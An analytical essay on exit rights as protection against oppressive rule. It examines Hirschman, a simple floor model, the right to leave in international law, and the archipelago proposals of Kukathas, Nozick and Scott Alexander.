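# Exit rights and archipelago arrangements as protection against oppressive rule

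## What a right to leave is meant to guarantee

An exit right is a guaranteed freedom to leave a community or state for good. International law has recognised such a right since 1948, as one liberty among many. Some writers give it a much larger role in an imagined archipelago, a world of many self-governing communities between which people may move. Each community lives by its own rules, however strict or strange they look to outsiders. Supporters of the arrangement rely on the freedom to leave, rather than on shared values, to prevent the worst outcomes. The philosopher Robert Nozick and the blogger Scott Alexander both sketched worlds of this kind, with a common authority to protect people who want to leave.

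A right to leave is appealing because people with different values might still agree on it. Minimum standards for the treatment of people usually rest on values, such as a list of rights or a view of what children need, and people who do not share those values may dispute the standards indefinitely. A monk and a libertarian agree on little about what makes a decent life, yet both might accept that nobody should have to stay in a place they cannot bear. Letting people leave is still a large concession for a community whose members believe that leavers lose their souls.

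### A floor instead of a shared ideal

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill give a reason to take the disagreement seriously in *No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future. They argue that very good futures are a narrow target. They call a future "mostly great" if it achieves at least half the value of the best future humanity could feasibly reach, and a "eutopia" if it achieves at least 90 per cent. They think most futures, including rich and peaceful ones, fall short of even the lower threshold unless people deliberately aim higher.

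Their main reason is that flaws may multiply instead of adding up. In a simple model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each scored at random between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average score of each is 0.5, but the average product is only about 0.03, because a single low score makes the whole product low. Moral views also differ over which flaws are serious. An opponent of abortion sees a catastrophe in more than 70 million abortions a year, a cosmopolitan sees one in preventable child deaths and restrictive immigration policies, and a socialist sees one in extreme inequality.

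Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" that comes close to an archipelago working as its supporters hope. A hundred billion happy people choose among many groups and cultures, and do almost anything they want so long as they harm nobody. They argue that even this world could lose much of its potential value. It might stay small when a far larger civilisation would have been better, or its people might wrongly treat digital minds (minds that run on computers and may have interests of their own) as property. Most inhabitants might never notice the mistake.

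A floor is a more modest aim. It is a level of treatment below which nobody may fall, and people can defend it without knowing what the best future looks like. A world could maintain its floor and still waste most of its potential. Conversely, if only total welfare counts, a near-best future could contain some people in torment. So the narrow-target claim doesn't undermine the case for exit rights, but it does rule out the stronger hope that free movement alone would lead people to the best available world.

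Moral disagreement persists at this lower level, though. An opponent of abortion may leave a community that permits it, but leaving does nothing for those the opponent regards as victims, who cannot leave. Anyone who accepts an archipelago has to accept having neighbours whose actions they consider gravely wrong.

### Exit, voice and two kinds of protection

The usual vocabulary comes from *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), in which the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways members can respond to a group that treats them badly. They can leave, which he called exit, or try to change the group from within by complaint, protest or vote, which he called voice. He thought economists had paid too little attention to voice, and political scientists too little to exit.

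Exit can protect people in two ways, and much of the argument about archipelagos depends on which one is at work. It lets people escape, and the threat of departures also puts pressure on rulers to treat those who stay better. Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, a short summary of the theory, describes both effects: people who leave no longer have to put up with the group or share in what it does, and their departure can also signal a discontent that leads the group to change. In *Voting with Your Feet*, the political theorist Mark Warren (2011) argued that exit can matter most to people who have no voice, because they may still be able to leave, and that it gives them an effective form of power that takes few resources to use.

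In *Exit, Voice, and the State*, Hirschman (1978) traced the hope that exit would pressure rulers to govern better back to the eighteenth century. Montesquieu praised the bill of exchange, a written order to pay that let merchants move wealth abroad without leaving a trace. Because rulers could no longer simply seize that wealth, he thought, they had to govern more wisely than they had intended. In 1778 the French statesman Turgot extended the hope from money to people, writing that the refuge America offered "will oblige the European Governments to be just and enlightened."

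In practice, the pressure comes from whoever can leave, and these may not be the people whom rulers treat worst. Hirschman pointed out that capital often flees countries whose governments plan to tax the privileges of the rich or spread the gains from growth more evenly, so the threat of exit can block a reform that would have helped those who stay. Emigration can also weaken protest. Many socialists, reformers and would-be revolutionaries were among the Europeans who left for America in the nineteenth century, and a study of Italy in the decade before the First World War found that the socialist vote was weaker where emigration was stronger. Yet many of the same European states were widening the right to vote. Hirschman suggested that governments may have found it safer to do so once many of the discontented had gone. If this conjecture is right, exit helped those who stayed, but in a very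 different way from the one Turgot had in mind.

### Who can really leave

The freedom to leave gives either kind of protection only to people who can use it. Formal exit means that nobody uses force to stop a person leaving. Effective exit means that the person also knows of alternatives, has the means to leave and has somewhere to go.

On a view associated with the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, people are free to leave as long as nobody physically restrains them, however hard leaving would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* gives the example of an extremely poor wife whose husband torments her and who is terrified of the outside world. On this view she is free to go, which many liberals find hard to accept. The political theorist William Galston proposed four conditions for a meaningful right to exit. People must know that alternatives exist,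 be able to assess them, be free from brainwashing and able to act on their own assessment, and be fit to take part in another way of life. Someone who spent childhood learning the skills of only one community may not meet the last condition.

One person's departure also differs from a group's decision to found its own community. Hirschman took examples of both from studies of central Brazil. Among the Nambikuara, individuals or families who thought their chief demanded too much or provided too little would join another band that seemed better managed. Among the Kayapó, those who lost a formal duel, sometimes a whole faction, had to leave the village and were apparently willing to set up on their own. Someone who wants to join an existing community has to find a better one that will take newcomers. Founders do not need anyone to accept them, but they need land, resources and enough companions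 to sustain a community.

Where people can easily move away, a large state may never form. Hirschman linked the lack of a state in several societies in Brazil and Africa to their members' regular practice of moving away, and noted that his clearest cases came from thinly populated forest and savannah, where unoccupied land was available. But he also found plausible other scholars' argument that abundant land encourages slavery where lords already hold power over labourers. Labourers who could easily farm for themselves are hard to keep, so lords have a strong motive to bind them by force.

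### A simple model of the floor

A little arithmetic shows how leaving and good treatment might be connected. A person's outside option is the best life actually open to them elsewhere. The exit cost is everything they lose or risk by going: money, family ties, a familiar language, perhaps their physical safety. Put both on a single scale with the life the person has now. The person leaves when

outside option − exit cost > life inside.

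A ruler who needs people as workers, taxpayers or soldiers must therefore offer them at least a floor equal to the value of their outside option minus the burden of leaving. The model is only an illustration, since nobody can measure a whole life in points, but it helps show which changes matter and whether they raise or lower the floor.

Suppose the outside option is worth 60 and the exit cost is 15. The floor is then 45, and a ruler who offers less loses the person. If the ruler builds a wall and the danger of crossing it raises the exit cost to 50, the floor drops to 10. Life elsewhere is as good as before, but the ruler can treat the person far worse without losing them. The floor would also drop to 10 without a wall if the outside option fell from 60 to 25, perhaps because the neighbouring communities had become harsher.

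| Situation | Outside option | Exit cost | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open border | 60 | 15 | 45 |
| Wall | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Worse life elsewhere | 25 | 15 | 10 |

Each person has their own floor. A young engineer with savings might have an exit cost of only 5, and so a floor of 55. Her grandmother, who speaks one language and depends on neighbours for care, might have an exit cost of 55 and a floor of 5. If the ruler can treat the two differently, the engineer's ability to leave does nothing for her grandmother. It helps her only where both live under the same rules, such as the same courts, and the ruler has to keep those rules tolerable so that the engineer stays.

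All of this depends on the ruler needing people. A ruler who can do without them has no reason to offer 45, or even 10, and may be glad to see them go. The threat of exit then puts no pressure on the ruler, and the right protects only those who get out.

The political scientists Clark, Golder and Golder (2017) worked out a fuller version in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*. In their game, a government has taken something worth 1 from a citizen, who can leave, protest or put up with the loss. Leaving gives her a payoff of E, putting up with the loss gives her 0, and protesting lowers her payoff by c. If she protests, the government either returns what it took or ignores her, and if it ignores her, she decides again whether to leave. The government gains L if she stays.

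Working backwards from her last decision gives the solution. If E is zero or less, she will never leave, so the government can ignore her. If E is above zero, she will leave if the government ignores her. The government must then choose between keeping the 1 it took and keeping her, and it gives way only if L is greater than 1. She therefore needs both a credible threat to leave and a government that depends on her.

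To apply the earlier numbers to this game, suppose life inside is worth 50 to the citizen and the ruler is considering a confiscation that would reduce it to 30. With an open border, leaving is worth 45, which is 15 points better than staying after the loss. That is three-quarters of the 20 points at stake, so E is 0.75. If protesting would leave her worse off by 5 points or less, she protests, and a ruler who depends on her gives way; otherwise she leaves without protesting. Behind the wall, leaving is worth only 10, which is 20 points worse than staying after the loss, and the ruler goes ahead with the confiscation.

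Clark, Golder and Golder then let the government decide whether to take anything, and a government that depends on a citizen who can leave chooses not to. The floor can therefore hold without anyone leaving or even complaining, which makes it difficult to observe. A population may be quiet because its rulers dare not provoke it or because it has no way out. East Germany looked stable, and its government looked independent of its citizens, until Hungary opened its border with Austria in May 1989. Protesters then filled the streets of Leipzig and East Berlin, and the Communist Party eventually opened the Berlin Wall. Clark, Golder and Golder infer from that concession that the party had depended on its citizens' support.

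They go further than Hirschman, arguing that voice works because people can exit. Hirschman thought that blocked exits could also strengthen voice. He expected owners of capital in the largest capitalist countries, who feel they have nowhere else to go, to work harder at influencing public opinion and policy. Ordinary people who cannot escape a bad government may likewise resist it harder. A floor of 10 behind the wall is therefore only what the threat of leaving secures by itself. Voice, law or a ruler's scruples may keep treatment well above it.

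A ruler who needs people can respond to departures by improving life inside or by making it harder to leave, which is a greater difficulty for the hopeful reading. Hirschman found an example of each. In Ireland, emigration reached about 15 people per thousand residents a year between 1956 and 1961, the highest rate in a century. Politicians began to speak of a dying country, and in 1958 they adopted, without opposition, a national plan to develop the economy and keep people at home. Emigration fell considerably in the 1960s, though Hirschman left open how much was due to the plan and how much to a weaker British economy with fewer jobs. East Germany lost people to West Germany throughout the 1950s, and in 1961 its government built the Berlin Wall. The outcomes differed because only East Germany's rulers were both able and willing to close the border. An exit right, if it holds, prevents rulers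 from making it harder to leave.

### What the law guarantees now

Article 13(2) of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1948, sets out everyone's right to leave any country, including their own, and to return to their country. The Declaration is not a treaty, but Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, binds the states that have joined the Covenant to respect the same right to leave.

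The Covenant also lets a state limit the right to leave if the limit is set by law, is necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights and freedoms of others, and is consistent with the other rights in the Covenant. In an officially proclaimed emergency that threatens the life of the nation, Article 4 lets a state suspend the right as far as the situation strictly requires. These conditions do constrain states, but terms such as "national security" and "public order" give a government that wants to keep people from leaving considerable room to argue that its restrictions qualify.

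The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, interprets the right to leave broadly. Its *General Comment No. 27* (1999) calls liberty of movement "an indispensable condition for the free development of a person". The passage on departure, which also appears in the collection *General Comments and Recommendations*, covers permanent emigration as well as travel. A state may not make the freedom to leave depend on a person's purpose or on how long they plan to stay away. Both the state where a person lives and their state of citizenship have obligations, since a government can trap its nationals abroad, or keep them at home, by refusing them a passport.

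These rules mainly protect formal exit, and mainly from states. They forbid a government to stop people from leaving without good reason, but they do not oblige anyone to pay the fare, teach the language of the destination or make up for a lost livelihood. Someone who wants to leave a religious community or a commune inside a country has to rely chiefly on that country's own law.

The largest gap in the right to leave is that no general right to enter another country matches it. The Covenant protects people only from being arbitrarily barred from their own country. Refugee law forbids states to send refugees back to persecution, but most people who want to leave a place are not refugees in the legal sense. The Human Rights Committee treats the choice of destination as part of the right to leave, but it says a foreigner facing expulsion may choose a destination state only "subject to the agreement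 of that State." People also cannot opt out of states altogether. In practice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, leavers need the resources to go and must also be appealing enough, or needy enough, for another state to accept them.

In the model, the law thus limits one part of the exit cost but barely changes the outside option, which greatly affects the bargaining power of people who might leave. A community where life would be worth 60 is not an outside option for someone it refuses to admit. If the best place that will take them is worth 20 and the exit cost is still 15, their floor is 5, even though their own government fully respects their right to leave.

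## The view that freedom to leave is enough

International law treats the right to leave as one protection among many, but Chandran Kukathas thinks a free society needs little else. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he argues that the fundamental principle of such a society is freedom of association. People may live with whomever they like, under rules they accept, and may leave when they no longer accept them. *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (2003), a review of the book in the magazine *Policy*, explains that in the title's metaphor a liberal society is the sea and the associations are its islands, none of which has to be liberal inside.

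Kukathas, as Fagan notes in *Escaping the Cultural Context of Human Rights*, asks who should have authority, whereas most recent political philosophers have asked what a good state should promote. His answer is a "society of societies" with many authorities and no supreme one.

### From conscience to exit

The argument begins with conscience, which Kukathas calls the most important source of human motivation. He claims that people think conscience should guide them, not that they always follow it. Acting against it causes anguish, and some people have chosen to die instead. Making someone live in a way they believe is wrong is therefore a serious harm, whatever their beliefs.

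He extends this protection to mistaken consciences, arguing that people do wrong if they act against their own convictions, even mistaken ones, and that outsiders should not force them to. Mises Review's *The Inviolable Conscience* (2005), an otherwise admiring review, sees a weakness here. Thomas Aquinas held that people who follow a mistaken conscience also do wrong if they could have known better, and it is not obvious why anyone must always respect wrongdoing of that kind. Kukathas's *Theoretical Foundations of Multiculturalism* suggests a possible answer. It argues that where people disagree about right and wrong, requiring everyone to meet one moral standard in practice means requiring them to meet the dominant group's standard. On that reasoning, a rule that protected only correct consciences would let the dominant group decide which ones were correct.

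People usually need others in order to live by their conscience. A man who wants to be a Catholic priest needs a church, and its rule that he stay unmarried is part of what he is joining. Freedom of association lets people form such groups and enforce the rules on members. Unlike freedom of speech, it is useful even to people who don't value freedom.

Freedom to leave follows from the same premise. A member who stops believing in the rules but has to go on living under them suffers the harm that Kukathas wants to prevent. This freedom also gives a community's leaders whatever right they have to rule. As Kukathas explained in *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?* (2001), their authority depends on the acquiescence of members who are free to leave. He counts members as acquiescing in a practice if they have not rejected it, even without full consent or enthusiasm.

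Kukathas argues for tolerating illiberal communities because state intervention overrides people's consciences, whereas toleration does not as long as members can leave. Suppose a religious community confines women to the home. If the state forbids this, believers of both sexes must live by rules they think wrong, and they can't escape these rules by moving to another island, because the rules apply on every island. If the state leaves the community alone, a woman who rejects the practice can leave.

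Toleration on these terms gives communities no privileges. Kukathas denies that a culture has any right to survive, to receive subsidies or to claim exemptions from the law, and a group that cannot keep its members' loyalty will wither. The wider society will not use its power to enforce a group's customs either. An immigrant community may arrange marriages according to its customs, but he thinks British courts were right to annul marriages that people had entered under duress. This reverses a common position among liberal philosophers, who would give minorities special support and require them in return to respect their members' liberal rights.

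### The fisherman and the value of an unexamined life

Many liberals would object that a choice to stay means little if the person never learned to question the community. Will Kymlicka, the Canadian philosopher who is Kukathas's main opponent in the book, holds that people should be free to assess and revise their aims in life, a capacity usually called personal autonomy. A state that made autonomy its goal could forbid a community from denying girls an education, or require it to tell its members about other ways of living.

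Kukathas answers with the example of a Muslim fisherman in the Malaysian state of Kelantan. The man knows little of the world beyond his locality and has little ability to evaluate his beliefs. But he is physically comfortable, has family and friends, takes pride in his skills and finds meaning in his religion. According to *Policy*, Kukathas suggests that such a man may have an interest in shielding his view of the world from challenge. Making him examine it would impose a value he doesn't hold and might damage a life that is going well.

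The example is persuasive against anyone who thinks an unexamined life must be a bad one, but the fisherman is content. So is Fatima, another of Kukathas's characters, who has accepted her role as a wife and mother in her village. Kukathas counts her as free even if she does not know that she could leave. In *Living According to Conscience*, Baccarini and Perhat (2021) imagine Meliha, who lives in much the same circumstances as Fatima but finds her community's view of the world morally outrageous. She stays only because she does not know that women live differently elsewhere.

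Nobody restrains Meliha, so by Kukathas's definition she is free to leave, yet she spends every day living against her conscience. The objection relies on the interest Kukathas himself starts from, living by one's conscience, rather than on autonomy. Freedom to leave does not protect that interest for Meliha. He could correctly reply that outsiders are welcome to tell her about other places, but that does not help her if her community keeps them out.

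### Why a costly exit can still be free

Suppose Meliha does learn of somewhere better, but the journey might kill her and she lacks the skills she would need there. Kukathas accepts that leaving can be extremely costly. In his view she is still free to decide whether to bear the cost, and "The magnitude of the cost does not affect the freedom."

He supports this with the case of an employer who raises a worker's wage to keep her. The worker now has more to lose by resigning, but it would be absurd to accuse the employer of anything illicit. This is a good point, because if having a lot to lose by leaving made people unfree, the happiest communities, whose members have the most to lose, would be among the most oppressive. Some authority would also have to measure these losses and decide which were excessive, and this would give it a reason to supervise every community's schools, property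 rules and family life.

Still, the wage differs from Meliha's case under the simple model of the floor. A higher wage improves the worker's life inside without changing her outside option or the burden of moving, so her floor stays the same. A community that keeps a girl ignorant of everything beyond its borders raises her exit cost, which lowers her floor. Kukathas can say that both women are equally free, but then a community can fully respect the freedom he defends while the protection that freedom was meant to provide falls almost to nothing.

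### Why he wants no power above the islands

In *Two Constructions of Libertarianism*, Kukathas (2009) opposes a central authority that would correct the worst communities, and he explains why by imagining two societies. Both start from the principle that nobody may initiate violence against another person or their property. In the Federation of Liberty, people may use force only to defend themselves, so nobody interferes in a community that leaves its neighbours alone. In the Union of Liberty, outsiders may also use force to stop violations of the principle inside a community.

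Kukathas argues that the Union's rule, though it sounds more humane, would require a court with final authority over all the communities. If outsiders may intervene wherever people lose their liberty without consenting, somebody has to decide what counts as liberty. Communities cannot each decide for themselves, because oppressive ones would declare that they met the standard. The court would therefore have to apply a single definition, and also decide who may intervene and where. Kukathas thinks the most powerful groups would probably capture the court, and could then suppress any way of life that didn't fit their own understanding of freedom.

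He prefers the Federation, though he admits that in principle every community in it could be illiberal, and some could practise slavery. Nobody would have to send back people who escaped, but outsiders could not break into a community to free those still inside. One possible exception is a rescue by an agent whom the captive has appointed, since the agent would be acting in the captive's self-defence. But rescuers could not force their way in to find out who wanted their help, so the exception would be useless to anyone who could not get a message out.

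This fits badly with *The Liberal Archipelago*. On Fagan's reading of the book, a community loses its claim to toleration if it impedes its members' exit, and political authority must uphold a framework of law in which groups can live peacefully. Someone must then have the power to make a closed community let its members leave. Yet in the essay on the two societies, Kukathas gives strong reasons to fear anyone with such a power, and he is willing to go without it, leaving the Federation's members with a right to leave that no one guarantees. He had published a shorter version of that essay in 2001, two years before the book.

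### Those who never leave

Some people will not or cannot leave their community even when they are free to. Children are the clearest case, since they did not choose their community and cannot leave it on their own. In a 2002 passage that Baccarini and Perhat quote, Kukathas admits that his liberal order could contain female genital mutilation, ritual scarring and the physical oppression of women, and that it leaves children in particular "at the mercy of their groups". A woman who leaves at twenty cannot undo what her family did to her at six. The threat that members will leave does little to protect a child, because the adults who could take her away may approve of the practice.

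Kukathas points out in *Two Constructions of Libertarianism* that every society restricts children without their consent. Parents and teachers everywhere try to shape what children want as well as what they know, and communities disagree about when childhood ends, so it is hard to draw a line that every community would accept. But it doesn't follow that cutting a child's body is comparable to sending her to school. The reviewer in *Policy* agrees with Kukathas that adults may form illiberal associations but disagrees with him about children, and would let the state remove those whose parents deny them minimal care.

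The feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin objected to Kukathas that some women who are legally free to leave may never be in a position to try. Women raised to feel inferior may acquiesce in almost anything, she argued, and families can coerce daughters in private. Kukathas asks whether his theory tolerates such inequalities of power and answers "inescapably yes". He disputes only the remedy, arguing that a stronger state might make the imbalance worse. He argues that elites who can dominate a small community are also better placed than its weaker members to influence a state, and that elites from different groups often have more in common with one another than with the people below them.

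He also doubts that the law can address much of the problem. A court can annul the marriage of a bride whose family threatened her, but it can do little for a woman who marries against her wishes because she believes she owes it to her parents. Treating her choice as not really hers would take away what voice she has.

Kukathas's main historical example is the treatment of Aboriginal families in Australia. For much of the twentieth century, governments took children of mixed descent from their parents and placed them in white foster homes. He describes most of these governments as well-intentioned. Officials thought they were sparing the children stigma and giving them a better education, but they caused severe trauma to children and parents, and the practice began to end only in the 1970s. The example is well chosen because children are the people an exit right protects least, and it shows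 that a state can use its power to rescue children from their communities to abduct them instead. This is a reason for strict limits on intervention, but one disastrous policy, carried out by officials who expected Aboriginal people to die out, doesn't show that a ban on genital mutilation would do more harm than good.

Kukathas returned to the subject in *Exit, Freedom and Gender* (2013), a chapter that opens with an 1899 letter from Raden Adjeng Kartini, a young Javanese noblewoman who longed to escape the customs of her country. She believed she could break with tradition, but her love for her parents held her back, and no state could have removed that obstacle to leaving.

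According to Martínez Vera's Chilean law thesis, *Claves para superar las deficiencias del principio de salida simple* (2013), Kukathas's chapter argues that the state cannot be relied on to solve the problem and may make it worse, so it should intervene only as a last resort. Change has to come from within the group, through the women's own efforts. Kukathas also says that people who leave must have somewhere to go, which requires more than the absence of force and is a step towards effective exit. According to the thesis, he further holds that the worse a woman's situation is, the stronger her incentive to leave. That is true, but she may still lack the means to leave, since the husband who gives his wife most reason to go may also control her money and watch the door. Martínez Vera objects that the theory assumes abilities that many women have had no chance to develop.

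The reply is persuasive in large part because a cruel state can oppress far more people than a cruel village can. Some of the people a village mistreats may be able to move to another, but moving between villages offers no escape from a state with authority over all of them. Someone who expects every kind of ruler to abuse power sometimes could reasonably prefer many small abuses to the risk of one that nobody can escape.

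### When one island is the strongest power

This reasoning depends on the islands being small compared with a state, but no rule of the Federation keeps them small. Kukathas writes that no authority in the Federation may subordinate another, "even if some may exercise enormous power in fact."

Suppose one island has more wealth and more soldiers than all the others combined, and its rulers close the border to keep their workers in. The neighbours are not allowed to force it open, and would lose if they tried. A few people escape anyway, and the neighbours don't have to return them or take them in. The rulers then threaten to stop trading with any island that shelters runaways. Refusing to trade is not violence, so this is not aggression against the neighbours. Islands that depend on the trade turn the runaways away, and everyone still behind the border loses their outside option.

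The rulers could also invade other communities, which would have the right to defend themselves but no means of doing so. Kukathas expects most people in the Federation to trade with everyone and stay out of other communities' quarrels, which makes an early alliance against the strong island less likely.

His reasons for distrusting a central state apply almost unchanged to the strongest island. A small elite may control the island, put its own interests first and do harm even when it means well. People on the other islands have no vote there. If the island becomes strong enough to dictate to the others, moving between them is no more of an escape than moving between villages under a cruel state.

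Kukathas could reply that a supreme court claims a right to obedience, whereas a bullying island has only its strength, so its neighbours may lawfully resist it, form alliances and wait for it to weaken. His stronger reply would be that a central authority would not help, because the strongest island is the group most likely to capture it and would then have the law on its side as well. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a guarantor. But the fact that the Union may fail to restrain a dominant island does not make the weaker islands in the Federation any safer.

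Free movement might help to produce the dominant island. If people and wealth flow to the most successful community, it can outgrow the rest without breaking any rules, and its rulers may close the border only afterwards. Kukathas conceded that his theory in its pure form describes a world with no political regime at all, which he called highly improbable. An island that can dictate to its neighbours is effectively a political regime. The freedom to leave protects people there only if at least one neighbour is strong or independent enough to take them in against their rulers' wishes.

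## The view that a common authority must protect exit

Anyone trapped on a closed island in Kukathas's Federation has to escape without help and hope that a neighbour dares to take them in. In the archipelagos that Robert Nozick and Scott Alexander imagined, a common authority would get them out. The blogger Curtis Yarvin, writing as Mencius Moldbug, designed a similar world with no authority above the communities, in which rulers let people leave because trapping them would be bad for business. If his design worked, exit would not need a common authority to protect it.

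### Nozick's imagined worlds

Most of Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) defends a minimal state, which protects people from force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does little else. In the last chapter he argues that such a state could also be inspiring. He starts from the idea that people differ too much for one world to suit everyone best, as the Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia* (2023) explains. He lists many people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses, Frank Sinatra and Gandhi, and asks whether one kind of life could be best for all of them.

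He then proposes a thought experiment in which you imagine a world and it comes into existence, along with everyone you imagined in it. Each of them can stay or use the same power to create another world and live there, and the people in that world can do the same. *Robert Nozick's Framework for Utopia* (2009), a Thousand Nations blog post about the model, notes that it unrealistically assumes people can leave a world or create a new one without losing or spending anything.

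Many of these worlds would soon lose their people, and Nozick asks what the lasting ones would have in common. He calls a world stable if none of its members can imagine another that they would rather live in and that they believe would also last. The second condition excludes, for example, an imagined world in which everyone else works for one member, because the workers would leave.

Nozick calls a world an association if all its members are free to move to any other world whose members are equally free. He calls it an "east-berlin" if some members may not move to some of the associations they can imagine. A country is therefore an east-berlin even if it stops only its doctors from leaving, or stops people only from moving to a particular rival.

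A tyranny could not last as an association. If you made yourself absolute monarch and exploited your subjects, they could imagine the same country without you and would all move there. The same goes for a ruling clique of any size. In a stable association, therefore, no group of members could do better by breaking away.

Competition between associations also determines how much each member receives. Suppose a doctor's arrival would make the existing members of an association better off by 30 points in total. They will not give up more than 30 to have her, because they would then be better off without her. But if they offer only 12, another association that values her equally can offer 20, and the bidding continues until the offers come close to 30. The associations cannot agree to keep the offers low, since she can always imagine one more that would outbid them. Nozick concludes that each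 member of a stable association receives their marginal contribution, the difference that their presence makes to the others. He has to rule out imagining people who want above all to be your slaves, since nobody could outbid you for them.

In the simple model of the floor, the exit cost here is zero and the doctor's outside option is worth what she contributes, so her floor is high. Someone whose care would take more from an association than they could ever contribute has no such protection, because no association would bid for them. Nozick allows two ways such a person could still be supported. Members may give away part of what they receive, and a community may follow another principle, such as equal shares, if all its members accept it. He admits that a principle everyone accepts could also be atrocious.

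Life may be less bleak for these people than the bidding suggests, because members can also enjoy things that take nothing from the others, such as good company. But perfect freedom to leave guarantees people only what they can earn by being useful to others, which is much less than a decent minimum for everyone.

### Real costs, debts and children

Nozick calls the real-world counterpart of the model the framework. It is a wide range of communities that people may join if the members admit them, and may leave or try to change. He expects people to try different communities and to leave or change those they dislike, so that the bad ones fail and others copy the good ones. He thinks this process would find good societies more reliably than any planner could, even if a single kind of society were best for everyone.

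The process works only if people can leave, and Nozick concedes that leaving is often difficult. Learning about other communities takes effort, and moving costs money. People with unusual tastes may not find enough others to form the community they want. Communities can invade one another, and some will keep their members ignorant of the alternatives to stop them from leaving. Somebody therefore has to enforce freedom of movement.

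He gives this task to a central authority, which would also prevent invasions and settle disputes that communities could not settle peacefully. The authority would not require communities to be liberal, so a community could restrict books and sexual behaviour, and a commune could refuse to exempt a member from equal sharing.

Exit rights would be difficult to enforce in several kinds of cases. A community may have paid for someone's training after that person explicitly agreed to use the skills at home. Someone may be abandoning a family or fleeing punishment for a crime. It is also unclear what property someone who leaves may take. Nozick offers no rules for these cases and predicts only that the principles will be complicated.

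Debts alone could make the right to leave useless. A schooling bill equivalent to 35 points would lower a person's floor as much as the wall did in the earlier example, even with no guards. If communities can set the bill themselves, they can keep people in by overcharging them, so the authority has to judge which debts are fair. To do that, it needs a view about what people owe for an upbringing they did not choose, which is the kind of moral question that supporters of exit hoped to avoid.

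Children raise a similar problem. Nozick thinks someone must ensure that they learn about the range of alternatives, but he recognises that a community might not want its young people to hear of a place of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away. He does not say how to resolve this conflict.

He also does not think that the freedom to leave excuses everything. He argues that it is reasonable to tell people not to join a community they dislike, but less reasonable to tell them to leave once they have made friends and put down roots there. He notes that friends of liberty never thought the existence of America made the practices of tsarist Russia legitimate. As a remedy, he suggests that people who join a community can insist on a contract that compensates them if it later changes, and can use the money to leave. This is sensible for founders and newcomers, but people born in the community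 have not signed such a contract.

People can also sign away their right to leave. Nozick believes that a free society would let people sell themselves into slavery, and he accepts that people could contract out of the framework altogether. If everyone did so, it would stop operating until the next generation came of age. In *The framework for utopia*, the philosopher Ralf Bader finds a conflict between Nozick's theory of rights and his model of imagined worlds. Under the theory of rights, a community may use force to hold a member to a contract. In the model, a person who has changed their mind and cannot leave is a victim of coercion, whatever they signed. The central authority therefore has to choose between enforcing contracts and enforcing exit. If it enforces contracts, any community can require new members to promise to stay for life.

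### Whether a minimal state is enough

Nozick identifies the framework with his minimal state. Kukathas denies that it has to be one, and his own Federation of Liberty has no state at all. Nozick argues that a minimal state lets people pursue any peaceful ideal, whereas a state that did more would favour some ideals over others. Bader, reaching a conclusion similar to Kukathas's, argues that this is a reason not to go beyond the minimal state but does not show that people need even that much, since a smaller authority, or none, might serve just as well.

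Bader also thinks the framework might need a larger state. In the imagined worlds, people can leave a community at no cost, so one that lasts must be good in its members' eyes. Real people may stay because moving is too expensive, because they are wrong about the alternatives, or because they would move only if others did too. A state that made moving cheaper could help more of them reach the communities they prefer. Nozick could object that taxing some people to pay for other people's moves violates the taxpayers' rights, but he meant the chapter's argument to stand without his theory of rights.

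A larger state with this aim could also do harm. Bader imagines an association that would not survive if one particular member left. Forcing that member to stay would harm them but let everyone else live where they most want to. An authority that tried to satisfy as many people as possible would therefore keep the member there. An exit right helps someone in this position only if the authority has to respect it even when violating it would make most people better off.

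### Alexander's UniGov

Scott Alexander's blog essay *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) gives the central authority a much larger role. In the essay, a wizard reveals an unknown archipelago and offers a free ship to any group large enough to found a self-sustaining colony. Religious conservatives, social justice activists, followers of Ayn Rand and people who want to lose weight each found communities with their own rules. The wizard then unites the communities under a central government called UniGov.

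UniGov has an army to which every community contributes, and uses it against any community that invades another. It may also order a community to stop harming others from a distance, for instance through carbon emissions, and may send in the army if the community refuses. Unlike Nozick's authority, UniGov also has power over media. It bars communities from broadcasting unwanted material to one another and lets each decide how much contact it has with outside information.

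UniGov makes an exception for children. It imposes strict laws on child-rearing, and its representative teaches a class to every child, whatever other education the child receives. Children learn there about the other communities, the basics of the world and where to ask for help in leaving.

In Alexander's archipelago, anyone who wants to leave their community can go to a UniGov embassy and get a free ticket. His example is the atheist, lesbian daughter of conservative Christians, who flies to a lesbian community the next day. If anyone at home tries to keep her from the embassy or threatens her family, UniGov burns down the city. Communities may turn migrants away, but the capital, which UniGov governs directly, admits everyone. A group with enough support can also get a ship and found a new community.

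UniGov also collects taxes. It may charge people extra if they use an expensive school system for their children and then move somewhere cheaper, to discourage such moves. Later in the essay, Alexander adds redistribution from richer communities to poorer ones.

These powers cover every part of effective exit. People learn about alternatives in the class, the ticket gives them the means to go and the capital gives them a destination. Meliha would have learned as a child that women lived differently elsewhere. The capital also strengthens people's bargaining position by putting a floor under their outside option, however harsh the other islands become. If life in the capital is worth 40 to someone whose exit cost is 15, the floor is 25. The grandmother whose exit cost is 55 still has no floor, since a free ticket removes only a small part of that cost.

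By contrast, the tax on leavers makes exit more expensive. Alexander recognizes that a daughter who has fled an oppressive community should not have to support it, and suggests that leavers might pay UniGov instead. The community would then have no reason to overcharge her, although UniGov might have one.

Alexander doubts that many people would use an exit right. Americans can easily move among fifty states with important policy differences, and neighbouring Canada is rich and shares their language, yet few Americans move for political reasons. He thinks property, friends, family and jobs keep most people where they are. So he treats the archipelago as a pure case to compare real societies against, and hopes they will move some way towards it, mainly through subcultures and online communities.

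EverythingWrongWithSSC, a user of the forum LessWrong, objects that readers learn nothing about the real world from Alexander's essay, because a wizard does all the difficult work. Other users reply that every model leaves things out and that Alexander never offered this one as a blueprint. The model helps people see whether a decision, such as letting California or Texas secede, would bring a society closer to an archipelago. This is a good answer to the general complaint.

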